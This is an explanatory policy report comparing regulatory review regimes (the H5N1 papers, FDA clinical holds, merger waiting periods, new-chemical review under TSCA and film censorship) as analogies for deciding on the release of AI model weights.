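In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers about versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. Fouchier's paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped pay for the research, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both.

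In December 2011, the government announced that the NSABB had unanimously advised the authors and editors to publish the general conclusions but withhold the details that would let others repeat the work. The NSABB had no power to stop publication, but both journals waited. *Science* made its support for redaction conditional on a government plan for giving the missing details to researchers who needed them. The government had no working system ready by the spring, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a further delay.

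The NSABB met again in late March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the findings could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication, a suspicion that Daval and colleagues also raise about FDA committees. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

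The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier than the NSABB did. It treated the manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and required him to get a licence before sending the revised version to *Science*. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April.

This dispute is the closest of the four to the release of model weights because nobody could take the information back after publication. By contrast, a regulator can order a drug off the market, and an agency can run a reservoir differently next year. The NSABB changed its recommendation from "withhold" to "publish", but the reverse change would not have been useful once the information was out. Waiting delayed the researchers by some months and kept both choices open.

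The redaction plan also resembles hosted access to an AI model, since both let chosen people use something without giving everyone a permanent copy. The government had to create a way to decide which scientists could see the redacted details. Deciding who gets access is easier for AI developers because they already have customer accounts.

The comparison has limits. A reader of the flu papers would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill to repeat the work, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a downloaded model. The flu researchers were also publishing through two journals whose editors were willing to wait, but a developer can put its weights online itself. Fouchier had already described some of the flu results at a conference in September 2011, before the NSABB gave its advice.

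### What gave the advice its force

| Advice | Publicity | Duty to reply | Legal protection for those who comply | Stronger power behind the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological opinion | Opinions can become public, especially through lawsuits | An agency that departs from one must explain why | Yes, under the incidental take statement | Courts and prosecutors can enforce the Act |
| FDA committee vote | Public debate and vote | The FDA must record the reasons for its decision | None | None that can readily compel the FDA to follow the vote |
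| NTSB recommendation | Free public database | The Secretary must reply within 90 days | None | Congress can turn the advice into law |
| NSABB advice on H5N1 | The government announced it | None | None | Research funding and, for one paper, Dutch export controls |

Publicity helps most when someone other than the recipient can act on the advice. Medicare could limit payment for aducanumab after the FDA had approved it, and Congress could require the train controls that regulators had not required. When only the people who have already decided to go ahead can act, a public warning may do little more than embarrass them.

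A duty to reply imposes little burden and makes it harder to stay silent, but the Secretary of Transportation can satisfy it by refusing every recommendation with reasons. Biological opinions have more force because violating the Endangered Species Act carries penalties, which agencies can avoid by complying with the incidental take statement. The journals in the H5N1 case had no such incentive, and their willingness to wait depended largely on goodwill and on the expectation that the delay would end.

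The agencies also differ in whether they must seek advice. A federal agency whose project may harm a protected species has to consult the Service, while the FDA can usually decide not to convene a committee. The FDA follows most committee votes, but that did not help the public in the 2025 cases where it never asked for a vote.

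## How does an FDA clinical hold stop a trial, and how does it end?

The FDA's outside advisers can only make recommendations, but its staff can put a drug trial on clinical hold by telephoning the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial).

### Thirty days, then permission

An investigational new drug application, or IND, is a request for an exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. It describes how the sponsor makes the drug, how it affected animals, and how the trial will run. The animal safety studies alone typically take 12 to 18 months.

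The application takes effect 30 calendar days after the FDA receives it unless the agency has imposed a hold by then, according to the FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2023), a procedure manual for the centre that reviews vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products. The trial can then begin without the FDA's explicit approval, provided an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, has approved the plan.

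In practice, hearing nothing from the FDA makes some hospitals and investors nervous. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) reports on a March 2026 meeting where drug companies, hospitals, patient groups and regulators discussed early trials. The biotechnology industry's trade association paid for the meeting. The report describes hospitals that refuse to start a trial until they hear from the FDA, and companies that have to explain to their investors why they have no letter. For some trials but not others, the FDA confirms in writing that the trial is safe to proceed, and it has occasionally contacted sponsors after the 30 days were up.

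### What the FDA may object to

Section 312.42 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs clinical holds. A complete hold stops every trial under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of that work, such as one trial or part of a trial. If a trial on hold is already running, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants and must take existing participants off it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

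The grounds on which the FDA may impose a hold depend on the trial's phase. Phase 1 trials usually give a drug to between 20 and 80 people to learn about safety and dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials test the drug on several hundred to several thousand.

The FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial if it would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the doctors running it lack the right training, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. It may also hold a trial if the investigator brochure, which tells those doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug, is misleading or incomplete. The fifth ground, which has more to do with fairness than danger, is that a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm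 their fertility or their offspring.

The FDA gives examples of problems that can justify a hold. The drug may contain impurities that nobody has identified well enough to judge, or it may break down before the trial ends. The animal studies may not support the dose. The sponsor may also plan to treat all the participants at once with a drug that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction, so doctors could not see how the first person responded before treating the second.

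For Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, the FDA may also object that the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". A badly designed trial exposes people, possibly hundreds in these later phases, to risk without producing a usable answer. The deficiency must be clear, so a design can be weaker than the FDA would like without justifying a hold.

### One hold, by date

Suppose the biologics centre receives an application on Monday 2 March 2026, and a reviewer finds no evidence that the drug will stay stable for the length of the trial. Unless participants face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to settle the matter with the sponsor before it orders a hold. Staff aim to send their questions by day 21, which is 23 March. They give their recommendation to the director of the responsible clinical division at least two business days before the deadline of Wednesday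 1 April, and the director decides. If the problem remains, the FDA must tell the sponsor by that deadline that the trial may not start, and it can do so by email.

The centre must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, so by 1 May. Its letter gives the specific reasons and the steps the sponsor should take. The letter may contain other comments, but staff must mark them as separate so that the sponsor can tell which points it has to answer to get the hold lifted.

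The sponsor can take as long as it likes to reply. Suppose it tests a new batch and replies on 1 September. If the reply deals with every listed deficiency, it counts as a complete response, and the FDA must answer within 30 days, by 1 October. According to the FDA, Congress passed a law in 1997 requiring it to answer complete responses. If the sponsor leaves something out, the 30-day limit on a decision does not apply. The FDA tells the sponsor that the reply is incomplete, and the hold continues. The hold also continues if the reply reveals a new problem.

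The hold reverses the default. In March the trial would have gone ahead if the FDA had not responded, but from 1 April it stays stopped until the FDA allows it to proceed. The trial would remain on hold even if the FDA missed its deadline in October. If the hold is still in force on 1 April 2027, the FDA may make the application inactive.

A sponsor who thinks the FDA is wrong can go to the agency's ombudsman or use its formal dispute process. Sponsors use the formal process only about ten times a year, counting disputes of every kind, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Dispute Resolution Process Invoked About 10 Times Annually*. Most sponsors presumably find it easier to supply the missing data than to dispute the need for it.

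Lawsuits are rarer still, but the gene therapy company Regenxbio filed one in November 2019, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). The company complained that the FDA had put its trials of an eye treatment on hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later, though it might have done so without the lawsuit.

### Two holds on one gene therapy

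Regenxbio was in dispute with the FDA again in January 2026 over two treatments for rare inherited diseases that damage children's brains. Each uses a modified virus to deliver a working gene to the central nervous system in a single dose. RGX-111 is for Hurler syndrome and RGX-121 is for Hunter syndrome, which mainly affects boys.

A routine scan had found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who received RGX-111 four years earlier. Regenxbio (2026) announced on 28 January that DNA from the virus had inserted itself into the tumour's genome, and that a gene that can promote cancer was overactive there. The company stressed that nobody had established the cause. It had seen no tumours in the other nine children treated with RGX-111 or in the 32 treated with RGX-121.

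The FDA put both programmes on hold, citing similarities between the products and between the patients. Regenxbio's chief executive, Curran Simpson, said the company was surprised that the hold covered RGX-121, and argued that boys with Hunter syndrome would decline further during a delay. The company had not yet received the full hold letter, which would give all the FDA's reasons.

Regenxbio was also waiting for permission to sell RGX-121, which the FDA refused in February, according to BioWorld's *Regenxbio’s MPS II gene therapy gets CRL* (2026). The company appealed. In June it said that FDA staff had dropped the idea that it might need a placebo-controlled trial, and it prepared to apply again, according to Gardner's *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* (2026).

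After the January hold, Regenxbio began scanning participants' spines as well as their brains. On 24 August, Regenxbio (2026) disclosed that the scans had found a small nodule or cyst in five children who had received RGX-121 three to six years earlier. None had symptoms, and radiologists thought the growths were probably benign. The FDA imposed a new hold, and the company put off its application to sell the treatment. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) counted this as the programme's second hold of the year, so the first had presumably ended by then.

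The FDA's decision to treat the two products as sharing a risk looks better supported after August than it did in January, because the extra scans found at least one spinal growth among patients given the therapy that the company had defended. But doctors do not normally scan the spines of children with Hunter syndrome, so nobody knows how many untreated boys have similar growths. If many do, the second hold may be delaying a useful treatment because of something the disease itself causes.

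Other recent holds have ended more clearly. NeurologyLive's *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Trial for Gene Editing Therapy Nex-Z* (2026) reports that the FDA lifted its hold on one of Intellia Therapeutics' gene-editing trials in January 2026 after agreeing on closer monitoring of participants' livers, although a related trial stayed on hold. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* includes two cases from 2024. The FDA let Biomea Fusion resume its diabetes trials within four months, after a safety review found no confirmed serious liver injury. Rapt Therapeutics abandoned its drug for eczema and asthma about nine months after the FDA stopped the trials.

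### How many holds, and for what

Researchers reviewed all 1,410 initial applications that the FDA's drug centre, which is separate from its biologics centre, received in fiscal 2013. The centre had put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold during the first 30 days. The researchers sorted these holds by cause and checked which were still in force a year later. Manufacturing problems were the most common cause, followed by problems with the clinical plan and then animal toxicology. Commercial and academic sponsors fared about equally, as did drugs for rare and common diseases.

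More than half of the 125 became active within a year of the hold. The rest were still on hold or otherwise inactive. Some sponsors may have been unable to fix the defect, and others may have run out of money or interest.

The 8.9 percent figure probably understates the review's effect. It leaves out defects that sponsors corrected during the 30 days, when the FDA tried to resolve problems informally, and trials that sponsors never proposed because they expected a hold.

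Manufacturing defects can make a drug dangerous even if its active ingredient is harmless. *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, by Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues, covers more than 1,000 applications that the drug centre received between June 2016 and June 2021. It classifies the quality problems in 147 commercial and 211 research applications that the FDA had put on hold. Such problems are common enough for the FDA to study them systematically to help its reviewers. The figures do not give a hold rate, however, because the sample covers five years and the centre receives well over 1,000 new applications every year.

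For conventional drugs, the usual problems are missing tests of the batches that participants will receive, weak evidence that those batches will stay stable, and loose quality specifications, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. For biological products, they include poor measures of potency and inadequate steps to remove viruses. Sponsors can usually fix these problems, but not always quickly. Among cell and gene therapy applications from 2020 to 2022, manufacturing problems accounted for 21 percent of holds and took an average of six months to resolve.

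The latest published totals cover all holds, including those on trials already running. The drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal 2022, 259 complete and 121 partial, according to Pink Sheet. That was the most in 12 years, up from 234 in 2018 and 198 in 2012. The biologics centre imposed 115 in calendar 2022. Its holds on cell and gene therapies had fallen by about half since 2018, from 147 to 70, although two members of Congress wrote to the centre in March 2023 to complain of a reported increase.

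The FDA's drug centre had 15,124 applications with some activity in 2025, according to *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity*. The 380 holds would be about 2.5 percent of that total, though this is only a rough guide because the two figures are not from the same year. Many holds fall on older applications, so dividing by only the 1,960 new applications received in 2025, a figure from the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*, would give a badly inflated rate of almost a fifth.

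### Why a pause suits a trial

A drug's first human trial exposes a few dozen people, and the number grows only as evidence accumulates. The FDA can let a Phase 1 trial begin based on animal studies, which predict effects in people imperfectly, because a mistake at that point will harm relatively few. A hold at any stage also protects everyone who would have taken part in later trials.

Trial doctors also know who is at risk. They examine these people and report anything that goes wrong, so a single case can stop a large trial. In February 2025 Moderna disclosed that the FDA had halted its Phase 3 trial of a norovirus vaccine after one participant developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Doctors would find it much harder to notice one such case and connect it to a drug already on general sale.

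A hold can usually stop dosing as well. The sponsor controls the supply of an experimental drug, so an order to that one company affects everyone taking it. After a participant stops taking a daily pill, the drug normally leaves the body within days or weeks, and the trial can resume if the concern proves unfounded.

A clinical hold cannot withdraw a one-time gene therapy from patients who have already received it. The August hold on RGX-121 can protect children who have not yet been treated, but doctors can only keep scanning those who have. The brain tumour and the spinal growths were both found years after treatment, so a hold may also come too late to prevent much harm. For products like this, the FDA has to rely more on what it learns before the first dose and on keeping early trials small.

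### Complaints about cost, secrecy and lost trials

Sponsors complain that a hold does them harm beyond the lost time. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, advice from the National Institutes of Health to small companies, warns them to treat a hold as information that could move their share price. Biomea's shares fell sharply on the day its hold became public. Participants at the Reagan-Udall meeting said that the reputational damage influences where companies choose to run their trials. They suggested that the FDA call its order a "notice of additional information requested" if nobody has yet received the drug, although the order would still stop the trial.

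A second complaint is about how the FDA explains its holds. The participants asked it to state the deficiency, the legal basis and a recommended fix for every hold. The biologics centre's own manual already requires most of this, so the complaint is partly that the centre does not fully follow its own rules. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that reviewers may begin asking questions on day 29, and that after several rounds "some trials never go off clinical hold". Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, blamed the number of cell and gene therapy holds partly on inexperienced sponsors and incomplete applications, but acknowledged that his staff's workload was also a factor.

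The complaint with the most political weight is that trials are moving abroad. In 2021 China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from HHS, the FDA's parent department. In April 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the average time from a company's first request for advice to permission to start a trial was about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China (Cooley, *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, 2026).

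Little of that gap can come from the 30-day review. HHS describes the American review period as comparable to those of China and Australia, and says much of the delay comes before the company files anything. After the 30 days, ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can add as much as 13 months.

Holds may still contribute to the delay indirectly. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, sponsors who are unsure what the FDA wants submit more data than it needs, because submitting less seems to risk a hold. HHS thinks companies could save 6 to 12 months by supplying only what a Phase 1 trial requires. A hold applies only in the United States. Fierce Biotech reported that after the FDA put Denali's planned Phase 1 trial on hold in December 2025, the company still intended to apply to run a trial in Europe.

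In Australia, a sponsor can notify the national regulator of a trial without the regulator assessing its data, and an ethics committee reviews the science and the ethics. Eglovitch's *FDA budget proposal* (2026) reported that the FDA proposed a notification pathway for Phase 1 trials in its April 2026 budget request. NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology and national security, lists the pathway among the agency's legislative proposals, so Congress would need to act on it. House appropriators later encouraged a pilot in which review boards at academic hospitals would examine lower-risk applications in place of a full FDA sign-off, according to The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off*.

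The pilot that the FDA (2026) launched in September is more cautious. Outside research institutions help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA reviews each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the full application. The agency hopes to find defects early enough to avoid a hold, but it keeps the power to impose one.

The main argument for keeping a full review is that a hasty first trial puts participants at risk, while the company profits from speed. Healthy volunteers take an untested drug they do not need. Patients may hope to benefit, but early trials can kill them too. Orum Therapeutics ended a Phase 1 cancer study in April 2025, months after reporting a patient's death. A company that waits an extra month loses money and perhaps its lead over a competitor.

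This objection applies less to Australia's system, which moves the scientific review to another body instead of abolishing it. The Reagan-Udall participants described the Australian committees as well staffed for the work. American hospital boards would need comparable expertise in toxicology and manufacturing, and some now wait for the FDA's 30 days to pass before they look at the trial plan.

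## What happens if the reviewer is silent, and who must go to court?

A drug trial may begin if the FDA has not objected within 30 days, but under other laws the activity stays forbidden if the reviewer misses the deadline. Regimes also differ on which side must go to court, and that side often gives way because lawsuits are slow and expensive. Merger control, chemical regulation and film censorship in the United States have differed on both points. The chemicals law is especially informative because Congress reversed its default rule in 2016 but kept the same agency and 90-day deadline.

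### Mergers may close unless the government sues

Before 1976, a company could often buy a rival before the government had worked out whether the purchase was legal. According to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, consumers were harmed while the case dragged on, and courts often would not undo a merger even if the government proved it unlawful. By then the firms might have combined their staff and closed duplicate factories.

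The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to give notice and wait, but not to obtain permission. It covers most deals above a threshold, which rose to $126.4 million in 2025. The buyer and the seller must each send a form to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer (a bid made directly to shareholders) or a bankruptcy sale. If a deal looks troubling, the two agencies agree on which of them will investigate. Before the wait ends, that agency can issue a "second request" for more documents and data, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied.

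If the agency takes no action by then, the deal may close. To stop it, the agency normally asks a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps the companies separate while the case continues. The burden is on the government to show that the merger may substantially lessen competition. The companies must still observe the waiting period, and can be fined up to $53,088 a day if they don't. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because two of them had taken over much of the third's daily business before the period ended.

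Few deals reach court. In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions, of which 1,944 were eligible for a second request. The agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7 percent of these and issued second requests for 41, or 2.1 percent. Over the previous nine years, the share receiving second requests ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 percent. Second requests were far more common for the largest deals, with four issued for the 19 worth over $10 billion.

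The agencies took action against 18 transactions that year, including two that the companies had not reported under the Act. The agencies settled five at the outset. After the agencies raised concerns, companies restructured four others and abandoned another four. The agencies began contested lawsuits over the remaining five. Two of these later settled, and a third had yet to reach trial. That case concerned an alleged payment by the property site Zillow to its competitor Redfin to stop advertising rental homes.

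The FTC won one of the other two cases and lost one. It persuaded a judge to block Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a deal that would have combined the only two companies with ongoing clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. Edwards then dropped the deal. In the other case, the judge refused to stop the investment firm GTCR, which already owned a maker of medical device coatings, from buying a second one. The FTC says its lawsuit still helped by prompting the companies to sell part of the coatings business.

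Companies evidently change or drop some deals because they expect a lawsuit, so the agencies affect more deals than they challenge in court. The figures do not show how many harmful mergers closed because an agency lacked the staff or evidence to sue. They also leave out mergers that companies never proposed.

The default rule limits how long an unresponsive agency can delay a harmless deal. Companies can ask the agencies to end the wait early, and in fiscal 2016 the agencies agreed to 1,102 of 1,374 such requests. From fiscal 2022 to 2024 they agreed to only eight of nearly 3,000. But a company that got no answer still waited no more than 30 days, unless the agencies made a second request.

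A short deadline also makes the first filing important, because the agency has to decide from it whether to look further. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer form that asked more about the companies' ownership and markets. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. The agencies have appealed the ruling and gone back to a form almost 50 years old, which they consider inadequate for modern mergers.

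Investigations that follow a second request have recently become shorter, according to the law firm Akin (2026), although the agencies publicise relatively few outcomes.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical. Under the original law, the company could start 90 days later unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the EPA had made formal determinations on only about 20 percent of these notices. In most of the other cases, the company could proceed without a determination.

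In 2016 Congress reversed the default, as it had for new drugs in 1962. A company must now wait for the EPA to make a finding on its chemical and impose any restrictions the finding requires. The EPA may clear the chemical, allow it with conditions such as a limit on quantity, demand tests first, or ban it.

The table shows what happened to ordinary notices, excluding those for microbes or new uses of chemicals. The percentages in the third column come from the EPA's counts of its decisions, as published by GAO.

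| Year | Notices decided | Restricted, or held for testing | Decided within 90 days | Notices received that year and unfinished in May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 2018 | 207 | 73% | 3% | 10% |
| 2019 | 292 | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| 2020 | 237 | 45% | 8% | 27% |
| 2021 | 85 | 58% | 6% | 79% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 20 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

In each of these years, more than half of the decisions took over 180 days. The EPA still denies missing its deadline, because in almost all cases the company had voluntarily suspended the 90-day clock. The EPA can get this consent more easily now that the default has changed. Before 2016, a company that suspended the clock gave up the chance to start on day 91, but now it gives up very little because it cannot start without a decision.

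It is harder to say how much slower the reviews became, because GAO's figures begin on 22 June 2016, when the new law took effect, and include no earlier years for comparison. By GAO's count, the EPA finished 66 percent of reviews within 90 days in the rest of 2016, but that figure is a poor baseline because the period lasted only 192 days, and a slow review could not have finished in time to be counted. AFPM, a trade group for refiners and petrochemical makers, cites an almost identical figure for 2016 in its case for changing the law, *Congress has critical opportunity to make necessary fixes to TSCA*.

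AFPM also says that the EPA found an unreasonable risk in about 20 percent of chemicals before 2016 and finds one in nearly 85 percent today. The first number may be low because the EPA seldom made any formal finding under the old law. The second is close to the share of chemicals that the EPA restricted or held for testing in 2017, but that share was only 18 percent in 2019, under the same statute. A swing that large must have causes besides the default rule, such as changes in policy or in the kinds of chemicals companies proposed.

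Between June 2016 and May 2022 the EPA banned none of the 1,201 ordinary chemicals it decided on. It cleared 533, restricted 655 and held 13 until it received more information. Companies withdrew another 380 notices, though that count also includes microbes and new uses. Some companies may have expected a bad result, and others may have tired of waiting.

Staffing is the main confounder in any before-and-after comparison. The EPA went from making findings on a fifth of notices to making findings on all of them, while its funding for the work stayed roughly level for six years. The office responsible had about 300 staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, when it thought it needed 374. A reorganisation in 2020 moved about 15 percent of the staff who reviewed new chemicals to work on existing ones. By June 2022 the new chemicals division had two specialists in human health risk. Companies caused some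 of the delay by sending information late, which forced the EPA to redo its calculations, sometimes more than once.

Reviews of genetically engineered and other microbes fall under the same law and the same default. In each year that GAO examined, the EPA finished between 62 and 97 percent of these reviews within 90 days. It made only 159 decisions over the whole period, and microbes may be easier to assess. Still, a law that requires a decision before anyone can start does not inevitably produce a queue.

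Under the pre-2016 default, a shortage of EPA staff let more chemicals onto the market unexamined, and the public bore the risk. Under the current law, a shortage lengthens the queue instead, and companies bear most of the immediate cost. Companies have complained to Congress about the delays, but a person exposed to an unexamined solvent may never find out.

Delays can also harm the public. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are usually safer than those they replace. The head of the EPA's chemicals office agreed in 2022 that the delays had held up new products, and that companies sometimes design new products to replace riskier ones. GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* raises the possibility that slow reviews give older chemicals a competitive advantage. An environmental group told GAO that speed should not be a measure of success because Congress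 wanted thorough reviews, and suggested that companies submit complete information at the start.

GAO and the EPA also disagree about the cause of the delays. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that in January 2025 GAO faulted the EPA for having no standardised review process. The EPA had blamed a lack of staff and money. Both could be right, but more staff alone would not make reviewers follow the same procedure.

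### Proposals to change the chemicals law again

House Republicans published a draft bill in January 2026 that would make it harder for the EPA to take extra time (Borst, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*, 2026). It would also narrow the health and environmental concerns that the agency could raise (Bloomberg Law, *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law*, 2026). The EPA must currently consider any use of a chemical that it can reasonably foresee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would also require the use to be "more likely than not". A foreseeable use with a 40 percent chance of happening would then be left out of the review, however dangerous it was. The change would leave the default in place but make it easier for a chemical to pass.

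A Senate draft followed in February. It focused on new chemicals and would have let the EPA collect fees from manufacturers for another 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”* called the existing process uncertain and costly and said it discouraged innovation.

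At a hearing in March, senators and witnesses disagreed about whether the draft TSCA legislation would restore the old default of letting chemicals through when the EPA missed a deadline. Senator Alex Padilla feared that it would, because the agency was understaffed. Michal Freedhoff, who had led the EPA's chemicals office, compared that outcome to the 1976 law. But JD Supra's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* found only one route, called a stewardship pathway, that would let a company start selling just because the EPA was late.

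More than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Congress has so far acted only on fees. The EPA's power to charge them was due to expire at the end of September, which would have left the programme dependent on annual appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act*. A temporary spending law extended that power the same month (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). After the November elections, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might renew the fees for longer but would probably not make larger changes.

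### A film censor had to go to court

In 1962 a Baltimore theatre owner, Ronald Freedman, showed the French film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. He and a distributor had chosen an unobjectionable film to test the law, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Freedman v. Maryland*. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway.

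Maryland's law set no deadline for the board. If the board rejected a film, nobody could show it in the state until the exhibitor had appealed and won. The exhibitor had to start the lawsuit and then convince the judges that the Constitution protected his film. In the only reported case that recorded the timing, the first court ruling took four months and final victory on appeal took six.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It had ruled four years earlier that a government could sometimes require people to submit films in advance, and it did not withdraw that permission. But it held that such a system needed safeguards:

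- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- Any ban before the court's final decision may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that lets a court decide properly.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that because "the censor's business is to censor", a board might be less sensitive to free expression than an independent court. He pointed out that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. There were few such cases, and exhibitors presumably appealed when they thought they would win, so the reversals are weak evidence of how the board usually decided. They do suggest that it banned some films it should have allowed.

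He also argued that a theatre might not earn enough from one film to justify a long lawsuit. The distributor had little reason to sue either, because only four states and a few cities still actively censored films and it could show the film almost everywhere else. If neither sued, the board's decision would be final in practice even if it was wrong. Requiring the censor to sue prevents a film from staying banned merely because nobody thought it worth the expense of a lawsuit.

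Brennan left the details to the states but suggested that an exhibitor might submit a film early enough for the courts to finish before its scheduled opening. He also described a New York procedure for obscene books, under which a judge held a hearing within a day after the two sides set out their positions and ruled within two days after the hearing. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black agreed with the result but would have abolished film censorship, however fast it was.

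In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance because the 50 to 57 days it allowed before the city went to court was too long. Maryland kept its board but rewrote its law so that exhibitors no longer had to start the case, the censor bore the burden of proof, and a court would rule promptly. Exhibitors still had to pay a lawyer to answer the case, and when a challenge to the new law reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Douglas objected that the cost and delay of contesting a refusal would still deter them.

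### Permits that do not depend on content

Chicago's park authority required a permit for any event with more than 50 people. Campaigners for legal marijuana, who had received some permits and been denied others, argued that the authority should have to follow the film rules, which would have required it to sue every time it refused a permit.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Justice Antonin Scalia explained that a film censor judged what people wanted to say, while the park authority allocated limited space and protected visitors and property. A football team or a large picnic needed the same permit as a political rally. The danger Brennan had described, that an official would exaggerate the harm of controversial speech, was therefore much smaller.

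The authority still had to follow clear standards, and a court had to be able to review its decisions effectively. Chicago's ordinance listed 13 grounds for refusal, such as unpaid damage from an earlier event or an unreasonable danger to health or safety. Officials had up to 28 days to decide and had to give written reasons for a refusal. A rejected applicant could appeal to the head of the park authority, who had seven days to respond, and then to a state court. The applicant therefore had to challenge a refusal, as under Maryland's old film law, but the authority had a deadline and much less room for personal judgment.

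The campaigners' lawyers warned that officials could still favour some speakers, because the ordinance said that they "may", rather than must, refuse a permit on the listed grounds. Scalia accepted that such favouritism would be unconstitutional but preferred to deal with it if a pattern appeared. He also left open whether the film rules require a court to decide promptly or only to begin promptly, a question that had divided the appeals courts. A case that starts promptly but ends months later could be of little use to an exhibitor whose film opens on a fixed date.

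### How the regimes divide the burdens

| Regime | Default if the reviewer does not act in time | Burden of proof | Burden of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | The companies may close the deal | The government must show likely harm to competition | The government must sue before the deal closes |
| New chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | The company may start | Mostly on the EPA, which had to find an unreasonable risk | The EPA had to act within 90 days |
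| New chemicals since 2016 | The company may not start | Mostly on the company, since the EPA can demand more tests | The company must keep waiting or go to court to force a decision |
| Films under *Freedman* | The censor may not keep blocking the film | The censor must show that the Constitution does not protect it | The censor must license the film or sue within a short fixed period |

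## How does drug approval bar a product, and what has the bar achieved?

Between 1938 and 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA refused it before a deadline. Chemical makers could start production under a similar rule until 2016. Since 1962, a drug company has needed the FDA's approval, and must show that its drug is safe and works. This requirement has forced companies to learn a great deal about their products. It has also kept useful drugs from patients for months or years, and economists disagree about how much harm these delays have done.

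### From a sixty-day wait to a ban

Before 1938 a company could sell a medicine without testing it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early treatment for bacterial infections, which its chemist had made by dissolving the drug in a poisonous solvent similar to antifreeze. The product killed 107 people, many of them children. According to Bren (2001), writing in the FDA's own magazine, the government could fine Massengill only for labeling the product an "elixir" when it contained no alcohol.

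The next year the U.S. Congress required companies to file an application, with reports of safety tests, before shipping a new drug across state lines. The application took effect on the sixtieth day, though the FDA could delay it until as late as the 180th. To refuse the drug, the FDA had to notify the company, offer a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect.

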